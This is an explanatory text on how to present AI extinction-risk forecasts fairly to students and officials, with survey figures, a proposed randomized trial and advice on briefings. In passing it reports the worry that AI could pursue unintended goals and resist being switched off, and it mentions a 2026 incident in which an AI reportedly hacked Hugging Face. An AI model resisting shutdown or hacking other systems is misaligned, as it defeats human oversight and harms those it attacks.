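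> In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI is, with no deadline, to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle answer was 5%, but some researchers answered 0% and roughly one in twenty answered 70% or more. Another group was asked about losing control of AI, which is only one way this could happen, and their middle answer was 10%, so the wording matters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists' middle answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, or 30 in 1,000, while people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term events gave about 0.4%, or 4 in 1,000. Nobody can check any of these numbers yet. People who think the risk is high expect AI to become far more capable than humans, and think it could pursue goals nobody intended, resist being switched off and leave us no second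 chance. People who think the risk is low expect AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and think it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. Many AI researchers have ties to the AI industry. AI companies can gain if people believe their products are immensely powerful, but also if people believe they need no regulation. Organisations that work on AI safety may find it easier to raise money when people are worried. In 2023, people on both sides discussed what would change their minds. Many sceptics said a real case of AI seeking power would make them more worried, while those already worried cared most about whether researchers would find ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

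*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) lists misleading practices that a writer can check a draft against. One is reporting an upper bound instead of a central estimate, as in "researchers put the risk as high as 70%". Another is spurious precision, which is why the text gives the superforecasters' 0.38% as 0.4%.

Research supports some of the choices in this text, but none of it shows that the whole text works.

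| Choice | Evidence for it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers instead of "unlikely" | People interpret such words very differently, in studies of health, climate and avalanches | Whether rough guesses deserve to come first |
| Question wording | AI researchers' median doubled with a different question | How many surveys to include |
| Each side's reasons | Indirect: without reasons, readers may blame incompetence or self-interest | Which reasons are best, and in what order |
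| Sources' interests | Readers often overlooked them in experiments on other subjects | Whether mentioning them makes students too suspicious |
| What would change minds | Forecasters on both sides named such events | Whether it helps readers revise their own estimates |

Including the tournament is also a judgement. Without it, readers wouldn't learn that people with good forecasting records gave much lower figures. The hardest omission to defend is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face. If sceptics wanted to see a real case of AI seeking power, students should hear about a possible one. But mentioning it would tilt the text towards the worried side unless the text also gave a sceptic's interpretation of it.

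Students would probably remember the incident better if the writer told it as a story. But according to *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, most research on stories is about how they persuade, so that research offers little guidance to a writer who wants only to inform.

### A test of the text

Fischhoff recommends that before publishing a message, experts at least ask a few people like the intended readers to paraphrase it. If three of five students think the researchers predicted extinction by 2100, the writer should fix the first paragraph before spending money on a trial. The European Food Safety Authority calls for studies of whether audiences understand statements of uncertainty and find them useful for decisions, and describes the field as under-researched.

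The researchers would randomly assign each participant to read the full text, the single number, the verdict or an unrelated article. Before reading, a random half of each group would estimate the risk and guess what AI researchers had answered. The other half would skip these questions, since answering them could change how people read. Afterwards, the researchers would measure five outcomes.

- Comprehension: Participants say what event the forecast covers, by when, who made it and how widely the answers varied. They then do the same for a forecast they haven't seen before.
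- Both sides' reasons: Participants write the best case for a high risk and for a low one. A worried expert and a sceptical expert mark the answers without knowing who read what.
- Perceived fairness: Participants say whether the text favours a side, and which one. The researchers compare those who started with low and high estimates.
- Confidence: Participants say how sure they are of their estimate and of each comprehension answer.
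- Persistence: A month later, participants answer the same questions again, alone and anonymously.

Fairness ratings need careful interpretation, because people with strong opinions often see balanced coverage as hostile to their side. Materials can avoid much of this reaction. *Public controversy and citizens’ attitude formation about animal research* finds that a German information initiative on animal experiments, written in a two-sided, journalistic style, earned good credibility ratings and didn't provoke severe perceptions of hostility. A text can also seem fair to everyone because it is vague, so fairness ratings should count only alongside comprehension results.

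Participants should be more confident in their correct comprehension answers than in their wrong ones. If they become less confident about extinction itself after reading, the text hasn't necessarily failed.

With about 400 people per group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. A trial in schools needs more students, because classmates talk and share a teacher. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between classes of 25, the sample has to be 3.4 times as large (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 1,360 students in 55 classes per group.

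The main analysis should also include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, even hasty readers, so that the groups stay comparable. Kerr and colleagues excluded 301 people from their vaccine experiment for failing an attention check that came after the texts. They sensibly repeated the analysis with those people included and got similar results.

Four earlier studies of AI messages contain parts of this design, but none meets the full standard or tested a course. Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines at random but studied whether these distracted people from other harms. Battiston and colleagues questioned participants again after two months, but their statements were about jobs. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants write down both sides' best arguments, but neither their study nor the Harvard event had a control group. A test of a course would also need to compare it with other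 teaching of the same length, since students may improve just by spending six weeks thinking about AI.

### Why a shift in the average doesn't prove persuasion

Suppose some students start at 1% because they think all AI researchers dismiss the danger, and others start at 60% because they think all researchers expect doom. After reading the full text, the first group moves to 4% and the second to 30%. Every student has corrected a mistake about the researchers, but the change in the class average depends on how many students were in each group.

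| Students at 1% | Students at 60% | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 11 | 11 | 30.5% | 17.0% |

Students with the same starting estimate responded identically in all three classes, but a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the text alarmed the first class, had no effect on the second and reassured the third.

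A stable average doesn't prove that a lesson was neutral either. If a teacher told the second class that the right answer was 6%, and all 22 students wrote it down, the average would barely move even though she had persuaded every one of them.

A better sign that students learned from the survey results is that those who were most wrong about the surveyed researchers' opinions changed their answers most, while those who already knew those opinions hardly changed theirs. Some people with extreme answers will drift towards the middle just because they are asked twice, so the people running the trial should subtract the change among similar readers of the unrelated article.

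Researchers could also give half of the full-text group the sceptics' reasons first and the other half the worried side's. Both halves get the same information, so if their estimates differ, the order has influenced them. A month later, participants could read each side's strongest criticism of the text. Someone who raised her estimate from 1% to 4% for a good reason should be able to explain why she is keeping it there, or which criticism made her change it again.

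None of this can show that 4% is a better estimate than 1%, because nobody knows the right answer. A student who ends with an estimate of 1% and can explain why most researchers gave higher figures has learned more than one who adopted the researchers' median because it seemed safe.

### Staff who must act on forecasts

An official who has to write a budget can't leave the question open and may want a verdict. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* considers what assessors should do when decision-makers want to hear that something is safe or not safe. Calling something safe implies an acceptable level of certainty, so assessors can give a plain answer once someone has defined that level. Choosing the level is a value judgment that belongs to the people responsible for the policy.

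A briefing could therefore start with the official's threshold for acting. Suppose she would fund a precaution if the probability of an AI catastrophe this century exceeded 0.1%. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above that, so she can fund it without deciding who is right. If her threshold were 10%, both estimates would be below it, and she could decline without settling the disagreement. If it were 1%, only the experts' estimate would exceed it, so she should spend her time on the reasons the two groups disagree.

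Staff may also want a recommendation, which Brown counts as part of informing if readers would find it relevant. The briefing should separate the recommendation from the forecast and state what it assumes about costs and values. Covitt and Anderson point out that politicians who claim to be "following the science" also rely on political, ethical and economic considerations.

The test would also change, because an office may have only 40 suitable officials, too few to split into separate groups. Instead, each official could decide eight invented cases that vary the forecast, the cost of acting, and whether the briefing gives a single number or a full account. An official's decision should change when the forecast crosses their own threshold for acting, but not when only the wording changes. Officials would also explain each decision to a colleague who disagrees.

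The researchers could also show staff two memos on the same question, one candid about its uncertainty and one overconfident, and ask which analyst they would commission again. Fischhoff warns that experts will hide their doubts if decision-makers reward bravado. If most staff choose the overconfident analyst, better-written forecasts won't help them much. Six months later, the researchers could check whether the probabilities in the office's real briefing notes still come with a date, a source and the assumptions behind them.
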